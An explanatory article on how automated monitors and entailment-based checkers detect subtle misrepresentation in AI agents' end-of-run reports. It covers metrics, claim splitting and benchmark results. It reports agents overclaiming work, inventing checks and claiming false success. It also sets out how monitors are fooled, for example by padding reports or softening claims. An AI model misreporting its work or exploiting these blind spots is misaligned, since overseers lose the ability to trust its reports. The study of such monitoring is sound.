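# How well automated monitors detect subtle misrepresentation in long agent transcripts

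## What a transcript monitor checks and how its success is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It searches a mailbox or runs a command, reads the result, and chooses the next call. A run can take hundreds of steps, and at the end the agent usually writes a short report for the person or program that set the task. A transcript monitor is an automated system that reads all or part of the record of a run and flags problems. Some monitors look for sabotage or theft. The monitors discussed here look for subtle misrepresentation, a small, plausible difference between a report and its source that changes what a reader would believe. For example, the report might give a count that is off by one, or describe a colleague's objection as a mild preference.

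### The transcript and the report at its end

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading* calls much the same thing a "trace", and research papers often call it a "trajectory". In practice, a transcript is a long list of messages that starts with the user's request and ends with the agent's report. In between, the agent's tool calls (the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a file path or a search phrase) alternate with the tools' results, and the model's written reasoning may appear among them.

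Even assembling this record can take work, because agents sometimes hand parts of a job to other agents, whose calls may be logged separately. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to merge these separate logs into the main transcript before they could count the files an agent had actually read.

A monitor can check that a report matches the transcript, but the transcript itself may be wrong. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Tool outputs can also mislead. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research system at the Pilsudski Institute in New York whose tools worked correctly but printed results that left out details such as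 search limits or caps on the number of results. An agent that repeats such an output word for word misinforms its user, and a monitor that compares the report with the transcript will find no discrepancy. In one of Jeffries's tests, verifiers accepted wrong answers 90 times out of 90 with the faulty wording and rejected them 90 times out of 90 once the output included the missing details.

An agent's report matters even when the full record exists, mostly because few people read the record. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists those who rely on the report instead, including developers who handed off the task, later agents that resume the work with no memory of it, and evaluators whose scores may feed back into training. Of the 435 reports sampled for the paper, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.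 In one case it describes, an agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The error came to light because the user happened to ask how. The agent then also had to correct a status file that already contained the wrong count and would have misled the next agent to read it.

### What the monitor gets to read

The setup that takes the least compute gives the monitor only the user's request and the agent's report. The monitor can then detect that a report contradicts itself or fails to answer the question, but not that it gives a figure as 15 when the tool output shows 14.

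To check a claim, a monitor needs the source. Much fact-checking research compares one claim with one document at a time. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, ran their commercial checker on a public benchmark of 29,320 such pairs, each with a human label for whether the document supports the claim. The benchmark supplies the right document, but in an agent transcript a person or program must first find the right tool output among hundreds. Smyth and colleagues avoided that search by computing the relevant facts in advance. They gave their judge, a language model prompted to give a verdict, the agent's report and a list of the files that the agent had and had not opened, but not the transcript.

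What a monitor sees and what it is told to check are separate design choices. At most, a monitor sees every step of the run. The one in *Telling FIBS* (2026) receives the task, the agent's messages, each tool call with its arguments, and each result. It is told to score, from 0 to 100, how suspicious it is that the agent did something the user had not asked for. A monitor with these instructions could read the whole run and still pass over a wrong number in the final message, since misreporting a number is hardly an unrequested action.

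Researchers can also remove parts of a transcript to find out which parts a judge relies on. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not. Some judges in that study saw the full run, some saw it without the closing message, and some saw only the user's requests and the tool outputs. Researchers can also choose whether to include the model's private reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

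### One message and five altered reports

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a piece of software is ready for release. Midway through the run it searches the team's chat, and the tool output reads:

> Priya (security): 14 of 16 endpoints passed; hold the release until the two failures are explained.

An endpoint is an address where the software answers requests. A faithful report would read, "Priya (security) reports that 14 of 16 endpoints passed and asks the team to hold the release until the two failures are explained." Each report below makes one small change to it.

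| Alteration | The agent's report | Conflict with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number | "Priya (security) reports that 15 of 16 endpoints passed and asks the team to hold the release until the failure is explained." | Yes |
| Changed speaker | "Marcus (product) reports that 14 of 16 endpoints passed and asks the team to hold the release until the two failures are explained." | Only with the name on the message |
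| Weaker claim | "Priya (security) reports that 14 of 16 endpoints passed and would prefer to see the two failures explained before the release." | None |
| Dropped condition | "Priya (security) reports that 14 of 16 endpoints passed." | None |
| Invented check | The faithful report, and then: "I re-ran the two failing endpoints and both now pass." | None in the message, but the transcript holds no such call |

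The changed number makes the report and the message contradict each other. The phrase "the two failures" also had to change, because 15 out of 16 leaves only one failure. If the old wording had stayed, a monitor could have caught the inconsistency by subtraction, even without a source.

The invented check is an unsupported addition, because Priya's message doesn't mention a re-run. A monitor that sees only the message can conclude at most that the sentence lacks support, while a monitor that sees every step can look for the call and find that it never happened. Yang and colleagues draw a similar line between claims that the records contradict and claims that go beyond them, and they caution that lack of support does not by itself make a claim false. The two endpoints may well pass by now, even though the agent didn't check.

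Dropping the condition is an omission, since every remaining word is true. It is probably the most harmful of the five, because a manager who reads the shortened version may well ship. Removing only "until the two failures are explained" does a different kind of harm, because it turns a temporary hold into an open-ended one.

Changing the speaker changes the attribution but not the content. The change can matter because a hold from security may carry an authority that a hold from product does not. Priya's words don't rule out that Marcus said the same thing elsewhere, so the report conflicts with the label on her message, not with its text. The report can also omit the attribution, as when it gives "14 of 16 endpoints passed" as plain fact. In *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026) call this claim laundering when the claim is contested.

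Suppose Priya asks for a hold on the release and the report says she would prefer one. Somebody who asks for a hold presumably also prefers one, so her message entails the report, meaning that if the message is true, the report is too. A detector that tests for entailment can therefore pass the softened report without making an error by its own standard. Weakening is a kind of omission, because the report leaves out the force of the request. A firmer version ("Priya has vetoed the release") adds force that the message does not have, so it behaves like an unsupported addition.

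Of the five, only the changed number contradicts the text of the message, while omissions, additions, softened claims and removing the speaker do not. Park and colleagues found the same problem in stories that language models wrote from news articles. A claim-by-claim check found no contradictions of the article in 562 of 1,445 stories, but judges found that 34% of those 562 unjustifiably blurred who was responsible for what. The judges often disagreed (two of them agreed on such a distortion in only 27 of the stories), and the instructions invited the models to take liberties that no agent's report should take, so the 34% is a poor estimate of how often agents' reports do this. The same mechanism still applies to those reports, because deleting an actor or cutting the link between a cause and its effect doesn't create a contradiction that a checker could detect.

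None of these labels depends on why the alteration happened. The sentence is the same whether the agent misread the message, compressed it carelessly, or set out to deceive. Under Smyth and colleagues' criterion, an agent overclaims if its own transcript shows that it did not do the work it reported. The criterion "requires no inference about intent" and does not depend on the quality of the delivered work. This makes labeling much easier, but it also means that a flag on "15 of 16" is evidence of a misreport and not yet of a lie.

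### Catch rates, false alarms and what they hide

Suppose researchers copy 100 faithful reports and make one alteration to each copy. They give all 200 reports to a monitor, which flags 70 of the altered ones and 20 of the faithful ones.

The catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of real misrepresentations that the monitor flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of accurate texts that it flags, here 20%. Neither rate means much without the other, since a monitor that flags everything has a catch rate of 100%.

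Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad texts caught and the share of good texts accepted, which here is (70 + 80) / 2 = 75%. Ordinary accuracy can be misleading when one kind of text is much more common than the other. For example, one dataset that Hobbs and Hinson used has 501 supported claims and only 57 unsupported ones. A checker that accepted every claim would have an ordinary accuracy of 501 / 558, or 90%, but a balanced accuracy of (0 + 100) / 2 = 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

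Balanced accuracy can also hide differences that matter to someone mainly concerned with missed errors. Hobbs and Hinson's full system caught 77.2% of unsupported claims and kept 81.9% of supported ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%. They also ran two of its component models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims, and these scored 78.7% and 79.6%. But the first model caught 67.8% of the unsupported claims, while the second caught 79.5%. The first scored almost as well overall because it accepted more of the supported claims.

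Many monitors return a score instead of a yes or no, so their catch rate depends on where the user sets the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024) describes it, for medical tests, as the chance that a randomly drawn bad case scores higher than a randomly drawn good one. Suppose three altered reports get suspicion scores of 80, 55 and 30, and three faithful ones get 60, 20 and 10. The 80 is higher than all three faithful scores, and the 55 and the 30 are each higher than two. The altered report therefore scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one altered and one faithful report, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

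A yes-or-no judge can also have an AUROC if it outputs a confidence with each answer. Advani asked judges whether the agent had completed its task, then converted a "yes" with confidence 0.9 to a false-success score of 0.1, and a "no" with confidence 0.8 to a score of 0.8.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use. With the six scores above, a threshold of 25 catches all three altered reports but also flags one of the three unaltered reports, while a threshold of 70 gives no false alarms but catches only one altered report. A team that can tolerate very few false alarms cares about the result at 70. Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki warn that comparing two tests by AUROC can mislead when one is better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones.

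Paired discrimination is the flag rate on altered texts minus the flag rate on the unaltered texts they came from. For the monitor that flagged 70 of 100 altered reports and 20 of 100 originals, it is 0.70 − 0.20 = +0.50. A monitor that flags 60 of the 100 altered reports and 60 of the 100 originals has a catch rate of 60%, but its paired discrimination is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 and its balanced accuracy is (60 + 40) / 2 = 50%. The planted errors make no difference to how often it raises an alarm. Perhaps it reacts to any report that mentions security failures, which the altered and faithful versions do equally often. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, recommends paired discrimination after finding a judge that flagged 34% to 76% of faults that were nowhere in the text it read.

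Medical statisticians call the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate the Youden index, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Pairing each altered report with its original matters because a mismatched set of clean texts can make a useless monitor look skilled. Suppose the researchers alter only reports about security, and the monitor flags 60% of all security reports, altered or not, and 10% of reports on anything else. If half of the clean texts are about security, the false-alarm rate is (60 + 10) / 2 = 35%, and the monitor seems to beat chance by 25 percentage points. If the clean texts are instead the originals of the altered reports, the false-alarm rate is also 60%, so the difference is zero.

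Pairing needs an original, so it suits planted errors. When an agent misreports something on its own, there is no faithful version to pair with the report, so researchers have to compare the report with the records by hand, as Yang and colleagues did, and then count how many of the misleading claims and how many of the accurate ones a monitor flags.

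## Entailment models that compare a report with its source

A natural language inference (NLI) model can check a report by estimating whether its claims follow from its source. The model takes a source text and a claim and returns three probabilities that add up to 1: entailment (the claim follows from the source), contradiction (the claim conflicts with the source) and neutral (neither).

For Priya's message about the endpoints, a good model might assign 0.95 to entailment for the faithful report, 0.90 to contradiction for the version with "15 of 16", and 0.90 to neutral for the sentence about a re-run, which the message doesn't mention. Most checkers keep only the entailment probability and use it as a score for how well the source supports the claim. A low score can therefore mean either that the source contradicts the claim or that the source doesn't mention it.

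Natural language inference (NLI) models are usually trained on labeled pairs of short sentences, while an agent's transcript can run to hundreds of messages. Between 2019 and 2024, researchers tried several ways to apply these models to longer texts, mostly to check machine-written summaries.

### Four designs from 2019 to 2024

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, built FactCC, a classifier that reads a news article together with one sentence of a summary and labels the sentence consistent or inconsistent. Nobody had a large set of labeled summary errors, so they generated one with a program. The program picked a sentence from an article and stored the pair as a correct example. It did the same with paraphrases of the sentence, which it made by machine-translating the sentence into another language and back.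 To make incorrect examples, it swapped in another name or number from the same article, replaced a pronoun, or added or removed a "not".

The program produced about a million examples, which they used to train BERT, a small language model from 2018. On 503 summary sentences they labeled by hand, the resulting model, FactCC, reached a balanced accuracy of 74%. BERT trained on ordinary NLI pairs got 52%, barely better than guessing. But FactCC scored only 58% when *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested it on a set of summaries that reworded their articles more freely.

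Laban and colleagues went back to ordinary NLI models and changed the size of the texts they compared. They split the document into M sentences and the summary into N sentences, then ran the model on every pair. This gives a matrix in which Eᵢⱼ is the probability that document sentence i entails summary sentence j. Their worked example has four document sentences and three summary sentences, and the document doesn't support the last of the three:

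| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest score** | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

For each summary sentence the method keeps the highest score in the column, which comes from the document sentence that supports it best. It then averages those maxima:

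score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ Eᵢⱼ = (0.98 + 0.99 + 0.04) / 3 = 0.67

When Laban and colleagues gave an NLI model the whole document and the whole summary, it put the probability of entailment at 0.91, so the unsupported sentence had hardly any effect. How much splitting the texts into sentences helps depends on the model. With one NLI model, comparing sentence by sentence raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 70%. With the better model they chose as their default, it made no difference (72% both ways). They reached 74% by replacing the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, because a single unusually high score can otherwise decide the result.

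Zha and colleagues published AlignScore in 2023. As Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe it, the method works much like SummaC but with larger pieces on the source side. It splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 words, so that a claim can draw on several neighboring sentences, and splits the report into sentences. A model a estimates the probability that a chunk supports a sentence, and the score is again a mean of maxima:

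score = (1/N) × Σⱼ maxᵢ a(chunkᵢ, sentenceⱼ)

The model learned from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase detection as well as NLI.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, argued that the earlier checkers do badly on claims that contain several facts or that need several source sentences, so they built training examples of that kind. They split claims from Wikipedia into separate facts and had the large language model GPT-4 write two sentences for each fact that establish it only when combined. GPT-4 then worked all the sentences into one document. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a very similar document that might no longer support the claim, and they kept this document if a further check by GPT-4 confirmed that it didn't.

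One of these claims gives the capacity of a stadium in Tijuana as 3,000. In the supporting document, the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and a renovation has doubled its capacity. The version that doesn't support the claim leaves out the renovation. A checker can judge both versions correctly only if it combines the sentence about the old capacity with the one about the renovation. More examples came from real news articles with single sentences deleted.

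They trained a model with 770 million parameters on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 existing NLI pairs. About a fifth of the synthetic labels they checked by hand were wrong, but removing the synthetic examples from training lowered the model's balanced accuracy from 75% to 60%. The full model scored within a point of GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost.

MiniCheck gives each claim its own verdict and doesn't average over the report. It returns a score M(D, c) between 0 and 1 for a document D and a claim c, and the claim counts as supported if at least one of the available documents lifts it over the threshold:

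maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c) > 0.5

### What averaging hides, and what the minimum costs

Suppose an agent's report has ten sentences, and one of them misstates Priya's count as 15 of 16. The model scores the nine faithful sentences at 0.95 each and the altered one at 0.10. The mean is (9 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 10 = 0.865, so the report passes at a threshold of 0.5. The minimum is 0.10, so a monitor that uses the minimum flags it. At these scores, six of the ten sentences would have to be wrong before the mean fell below 0.5.

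Raising the threshold helps only for reports of about the same length, because each sentence has less effect on the mean in a longer report. A threshold of 0.90 would catch the altered ten-sentence report, but the same error in a thirty-sentence report leaves a mean of 0.92.

Taking the minimum means that a single mistake by the model can fail a faithful report. If the model wrongly scores 5% of faithful sentences below the threshold, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that a faithful ten-sentence report contains at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. For thirty sentences it is 79%. Real checkers can be much worse. The one that Hobbs and Hinson tested wrongly flagged 18.1% of supported claims, and at that rate 86% of faithful reports with ten claims would get at least one flag. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult reports, which would lower these figures somewhat.

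Laban and colleagues tried both the mean and the minimum, and found that replacing the mean with the minimum lowered balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 68.8%. Balanced accuracy doesn't separate false alarms from missed errors. Summaries of the kind they tested usually have three sentences or fewer, so the result is weak evidence about long reports, where the mean hides more errors and the minimum raises more false alarms.

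MiniCheck gives a verdict on every sentence, so a person can review a flagged sentence without rejecting the whole report. But false alarms remain, and at a rate of 5% per sentence, someone who oversees a thousand faithful ten-sentence reports a day has 500 wrongly flagged sentences to read.

### Where the sentence scores go wrong

So far the arithmetic has assumed that faithful sentences mostly score high and altered ones low. There are several situations in which they don't.

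SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck all assume that one piece of the source is enough to support a claim. Suppose a test log at step 40 lists the failing endpoints as refunds and invoices, and Priya's message arrives at step 210. The agent then reports that she wants the release held until someone explains the refund and invoice failures. The report is accurate, but the models give it a low score because neither passage supports it alone. Larger chunks help only if one chunk contains both passages. Tang and colleagues note that their benchmark doesn't require combining distant evidence, so their good results don't cover this case.

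The maximum can also cause the opposite error and score a false report as supported, because it takes the best match from anywhere in the source, however old. If Priya had posted "15 of 16 endpoints passed" after an earlier test run, the altered report would match that message instead of the current one.

A checker that scores one sentence at a time cannot resolve "he" or "she" when the name is in the previous sentence. For example, a report might say, "Marcus (product) has looked at the results. He asks the team to hold the release," when the request came from Priya. The second sentence matches Priya's message except for the pronoun, so the checker would need to read both sentences together to detect the misattribution. Kryściński and colleagues list wrong references of this kind among the errors FactCC does not handle.

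Filling in the names in each sentence before checking it didn't improve accuracy when Tang and colleagues tested it, and MiniCheck's accuracy fell slightly. GPT-4 did the rewriting and changed between 11% and 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. They suspect that the models were already resolving the references well, since the documents in those datasets mostly matched the claims' subject. Models seem less likely to do this well in a transcript where a dozen people discuss the same release.

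AlignScore is sensitive to number formatting. Wang and colleagues gave it a source that puts the height of a mountain range at about 2,000 feet. A claim with "2,000 ft" scored 0.98, and the same claim with "2000 ft" scored 0.02. AlignScore can also miss misspelled names. When they changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze", the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. Training on altered names and numbers made their own version of the model more robust to both, so at least part of this weakness comes from the training data.

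Calculation is harder for these models. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right answer and half with a plausible wrong one. A later version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters judged 51.3% of them correctly, about the same as chance. Checking a report that two endpoints failed against a source that gives only 14 passes out of 16 requires a calculation of this kind, though a very easy one.

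Even a perfect entailment model passes a claim that only weakens what its source says, as in Priya's softened request. FactCC's training didn't teach it to catch this, because none of its damaging changes softens a sentence. Rewording a sentence can also lower its score without changing its meaning. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) rephrased sentences with a negation, for example changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize", and found that MiniCheck often gave the new versions lower scores.

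**Logs and code.** FactCC's training data came from news articles, and MiniCheck's synthetic examples came from Wikipedia claims and news. Much of an agent's transcript consists of file listings, error messages and program code, which often have no sentences to split. None of these papers tested that kind of text, but even a change of subject within ordinary prose can greatly reduce accuracy. On claims about scientific papers, Rao and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 50.0% for the larger MiniCheck model, which is again no better than guessing. The same models are unlikely to do well on logs and code.

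Ramprasad and Wallace added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. This raised SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck scores by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one example, which they chose for its large effect, the AlignScore for a claim about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when they added a sentence after it asserting that the summary matched the document. The added sentence must have changed how the model scored the claim itself, because averaging 0.33 with a perfect score of 1 for the added sentence would give only 0.665.

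Averaging makes padding even more effective. If the agent in the ten-sentence example adds ten sentences copied from the source, each with a score of 0.95, the mean rises from 0.865 to about 0.91, even though the report still contains the wrong count. An agent could pad a report this way unintentionally, since many reports restate the task and end by saying that everything was checked.

### The five altered reports

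The table applies the four designs to the five altered reports about Priya's message. Its entries are inferred from how the designs work, not measured, so "can flag" means that the design could lead the model to give a low score.

| Alteration | Does the message entail it? | FactCC | SummaC and AlignScore | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed number | No | Can flag; training included number swaps | Low sentence score, which the mean can hide | Can flag the sentence |
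| Changed speaker | No | Can flag; training included name swaps | Low sentence score, which the mean can hide | Can flag the sentence |
| Weaker claim | Yes | Passes | Pass | Passes |
| Dropped condition | Yes | Passes | Pass | Passes |
| Invented check | No | Uncertain; training had no invented sentences | Low sentence score, which the mean can hide | Can flag the sentence |

Whether an entailment model detects a changed speaker depends on how the transcript stores names. Chat programs often keep a message's author in a separate field. If the monitor passes only the message text to the model, "Priya reports" has no more support than "Marcus reports". The faithful and altered reports then get equally low scores, and paired discrimination is zero.

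The report with the invented check has two sentences, one faithful and one false. If they score 0.95 and 0.10, the mean is 0.525, and the report narrowly passes a threshold of 0.5. A checker that judges each sentence separately would flag the false one. But it might well also flag a true claim that the agent re-ran the test, because the evidence would be a command and a block of output somewhere in the transcript, with no sentence saying so.

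Changing the threshold would not catch the weaker claim or the dropped condition, since both follow from Priya's message. A monitor could reverse the test and check whether the report entails the message. That would expose the missing hold, but it would also flag almost everything else in the transcript, because a report is meant to leave things out and the model can't distinguish the omissions that matter.

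### What has replaced these models since 2025

Large language models have taken over much of this work. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods as now in routine production use. One prompts a large model to judge a text directly, and the other is a pipeline in which a large model splits an answer into claims and compares each with a reference.

Ramprasad and Wallace prompted GPT-4o-mini to rate consistency and found that padding hardly affected its ratings and that it reliably distinguished real corrections from harmless rewording. However, it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the sources contradicted well-known facts, it rated the true but unsupported claim above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the sources were accurate.

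Newer small checkers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. ThinknCheck, which has 1 billion parameters, produces a short rationale followed by a yes or no. When Rao and colleagues trained the same model without the rationale, its balanced accuracy was 58% instead of 78%. ThinknCheck's most common error on general text was to accept a claim because it reused the document's words. This is worrying for detecting subtle misrepresentation, since a report with one changed number reuses nearly all of its source's words.

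*HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that gives a verdict and cites the passages behind it. Its base model can read about 32,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, far more than the few hundred words in an AlignScore chunk. It is therefore more likely to process evidence from two distant steps together, although a long transcript can exceed that limit too.

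Small models are still in use partly because they cost less. Tang and colleagues spent $0.24 on computing time to check 13,000 claims with MiniCheck, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Even a short text can require many checks. They cite a set of biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls per biography.

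The other reason is confidentiality. Bergeron, who works at a bank in Luxembourg, and colleagues point out that financial firms often have to run models on their own machines, which can fit a model with 4 billion parameters but not the largest ones. Such firms may also have to show which passage a decision is based on, and an entailment score alone doesn't identify it.

The older kind of model is also still used as a component. Gharsallah and colleagues propose a pipeline in which a large language model splits an answer into claims and a small off-the-shelf NLI model checks each one. The pipeline needs no training data, and users can replace either model when a better one comes out.

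## Checking a report claim by claim, and how often it catches real errors

To check a report claim by claim, a program splits it into claims, rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, finds the relevant part of the source, judges whether that evidence supports the claim, and combines the verdicts. An entailment model can judge whether the evidence supports a claim, but its verdict depends on the quality of the claim and evidence it receives.

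An early version is FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 and tested on machine-written biographies. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) describes FActScore as splitting a text into "atomic facts" to measure factual precision, the share of those facts that the evidence supports. Like the averages in SummaC and AlignScore, this share makes a single error easy to miss, because a text with one wrong fact in 30 still scores 97%.

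### The five steps on real sentences

*MiniCheck* gives an example from a summary of an interview about airline delays. In one sentence of the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, and experts disagree. The sentence splits into four claims: what the airlines think about weather, what they think about labor, and what the experts think about each. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor, so the claim that experts disagree about weather fails and the other three hold. A checker that reads the whole sentence at once has to notice one error in a sentence that is mostly right.

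The second step repairs claims that no longer make sense alone. *CREDENCE* (2026) splits a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim about special relativity and another that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". A rule then restores the missing name in the second claim. Agents' reports need the same repair for phrases such as "the two failures", which are unclear without the test they refer to.

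Like the entailment models, a claim-by-claim checker can miss evidence when a claim draws on distant parts of a long source. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured this effect by running one checker on whole documents and then on the same documents cut into pieces of about 500 tokens. The checker accepted 6% fewer claims on average when given the pieces, and the change was largest for claims whose wording drew on several pieces.

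Checkers usually pass a text only if every claim in it passes, so a text with one false claim will pass if the checker misses that claim. Godbole and Jia used GPT-4 Turbo to estimate how often several systems made errors when summarizing media interviews. It underestimated the share of sentences with errors by up to 13 percentage points, and the share of summaries with at least one error by up to 30 points.

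### How splitting can lose a speaker or a condition

The altered report credits Priya's message to Marcus. A careless split into the claims "14 of 16 endpoints passed" and "The team should hold the release" drops that attribution before checking begins. Priya's message supports both claims, so the checker passes a report that names the wrong person.

If splitting a report into claims drops a condition, the checker can miss a real error or flag a false one. Suppose the report says that Priya wants the release held until the end of the month, but the agent invented the deadline. If the split keeps only "Priya wants the release held", nobody checks the deadline. Now suppose a faithful report says that the release can go ahead once somebody explains the failures. If the split keeps only "The release can go ahead", the checker will flag something the agent never wrote.

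Newer splitting methods are designed to prevent this. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires a model to list the relationships within a sentence before splitting it, including who said what and any "if X, then Y" conditions. Each claim must keep its original meaning when read alone, and each quotation must stay attached to its speaker. *Clarify, Then Focus* covers conversations between customers and a company's representatives, where the same words mean different things depending on who says them. Its method stores each claim with its speaker, a link to the original turn, and a tag for qualifications such as "after I move".

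Splitting a report into claims can preserve who spoke but lose what they said. The splitting prompt in *TriQua* (2026) treats the existence of an opinion as the fact to check, and in its example "Critics described the movie as thrilling" becomes "Critics expressed a positive view". A checker that sees only the second version would accept it even if the critics had merely called the movie pleasant. Similarly, Priya's request for a hold could become "Priya expressed concern", and the faithful report would then produce the same claim as the softened one.

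Splitting sentences may not improve accuracy enough to justify these risks, since the model in *MiniCheck* matched GPT-4 without it. Splitting does show a reviewer which part of a sentence failed, and it may matter more for longer texts.

### A benchmark of real errors

The same paper introduced LLM-AggreFact, the public benchmark on which Hobbs and Hinson tested their checker. It pools 11 datasets labeled by humans, all of them expert annotators according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. Most of the claims come from language models' answers to questions and their summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings. One dataset uses human-written Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources. The errors are real mistakes by models and a few Wikipedia editors, rather than errors planted for testing.

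Annotators marked 22,832 of the 29,320 test claims as supported and the other 6,488 as unsupported. A system's score is the unweighted mean of its balanced accuracy on each of the 11 datasets. RAGTruth therefore counts as much as WiCE, the Wikipedia dataset, although RAGTruth contains more than half of the claims and WiCE contains 358.

LLM-AggreFact provides limited evidence about checking agents' reports. None of its datasets contains agent transcripts, with their logs and tool calls. *MiniCheck* also notes that outright contradictions are rare in the data, so a catch rate on the benchmark mostly measures how well a checker notices unsupported additions and is weaker evidence of how well it notices a changed number.

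When Hobbs and Hinson last checked the leaderboard, on November 15, 2026, the five best published systems scored between 78.5 and 79.5. All five are decision models, which pick from a fixed set of answers and give each a probability, without writing any text. The highest, nimble-v4-max, averaged 79.45. Hobbs and Hinson's own system, GauntletScore, scored 79.51 in their test.

A lead of 0.06 points is too small to be meaningful. AggreFact-CNN, one of the 11 datasets, has only 57 unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves its balanced accuracy by 0.88 points and the overall average by 0.08. The 95% interval for GauntletScore's average runs from 78.5 to 80.5, which includes the averages of all five published leaders, though the lowest is barely inside it.

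The top score has also risen only about two points in two years, even though language models have become much better. The best system when the leaderboard opened in 2024 was a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, which Bergeron and colleagues list at 77.4.

A frontier model did not do clearly better than a much cheaper one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a decision model that costs 187 times less to run, on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set. Astra's balanced accuracy was 73.8 and Jev's was 73.3. Giving Astra more reasoning effort raised its score by only 0.3 points, though the prompt told it to answer without writing out its reasoning.

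Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, and Astra accepted 14.1%. The company that employs Do Rosario and Atef sells claim verification, and the two have published all their predictions.

Both models were wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, about three times as many as would be expected if their mistakes were independent. Those claims may be hard for any model, or some of the labels may be wrong.

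### Several readers for each claim

GauntletScore is meant to catch more errors by asking more than one model about each part of a claim, using questions with a fixed set of answers. Hobbs and Hinson call these models "readers". Two fast decision models check every claim. A slower general-purpose model also checks the claim unless the first two both rate it as supported with high confidence, which they did for 20% of the test claims.

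A fixed formula then combines the answers. It starts at even odds that the claim is supported, and each answer multiplies the odds by a limited amount. The real multipliers are secret, but if a supporting answer multiplied the odds by 4, one such answer would raise them to 4 to 1, or 80%, and a second independent one to 16 to 1, or 94%. Answers that rest on the same evidence count only once. A claim holds only if its parts hold. In the benchmark, a claim counted as supported only at the highest level of confidence.

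GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two readers agree on it. This reduces false alarms but discards any error that only one reader notices, and the other readers are presumably most likely to miss subtle errors. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore caught 2.0 percentage points fewer of the unsupported claims than the slow reader alone, and accepted 2.7 points more of the supported ones.

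Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, and they keep its code, prompts and rules private, so outsiders can't rerun it. But they froze the system before the test and ran each claim only once. They also released every verdict, so anyone can check the score against the public labels.

| Dataset | Unsupported claims | Caught by GauntletScore | Caught by fast reader A | Caught by fast reader B | Supported claims GauntletScore accepted |
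|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | 57 | 57.9% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 95.0% |
| TofuEval-MediaS (interview summaries) | 172 | 58.1% | 47.1% | 43.0% | 91.3% |
| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 731 | 59.5% | 51.3% | 57.3% | 60.5% |
| TofuEval-MeetB (meeting summaries) | 150 | 72.7% | 64.7% | 60.7% | 88.1% |
| RAGTruth (texts based on supplied documents) | 1,269 | 90.8% | 78.9% | 83.3% | 84.9% |
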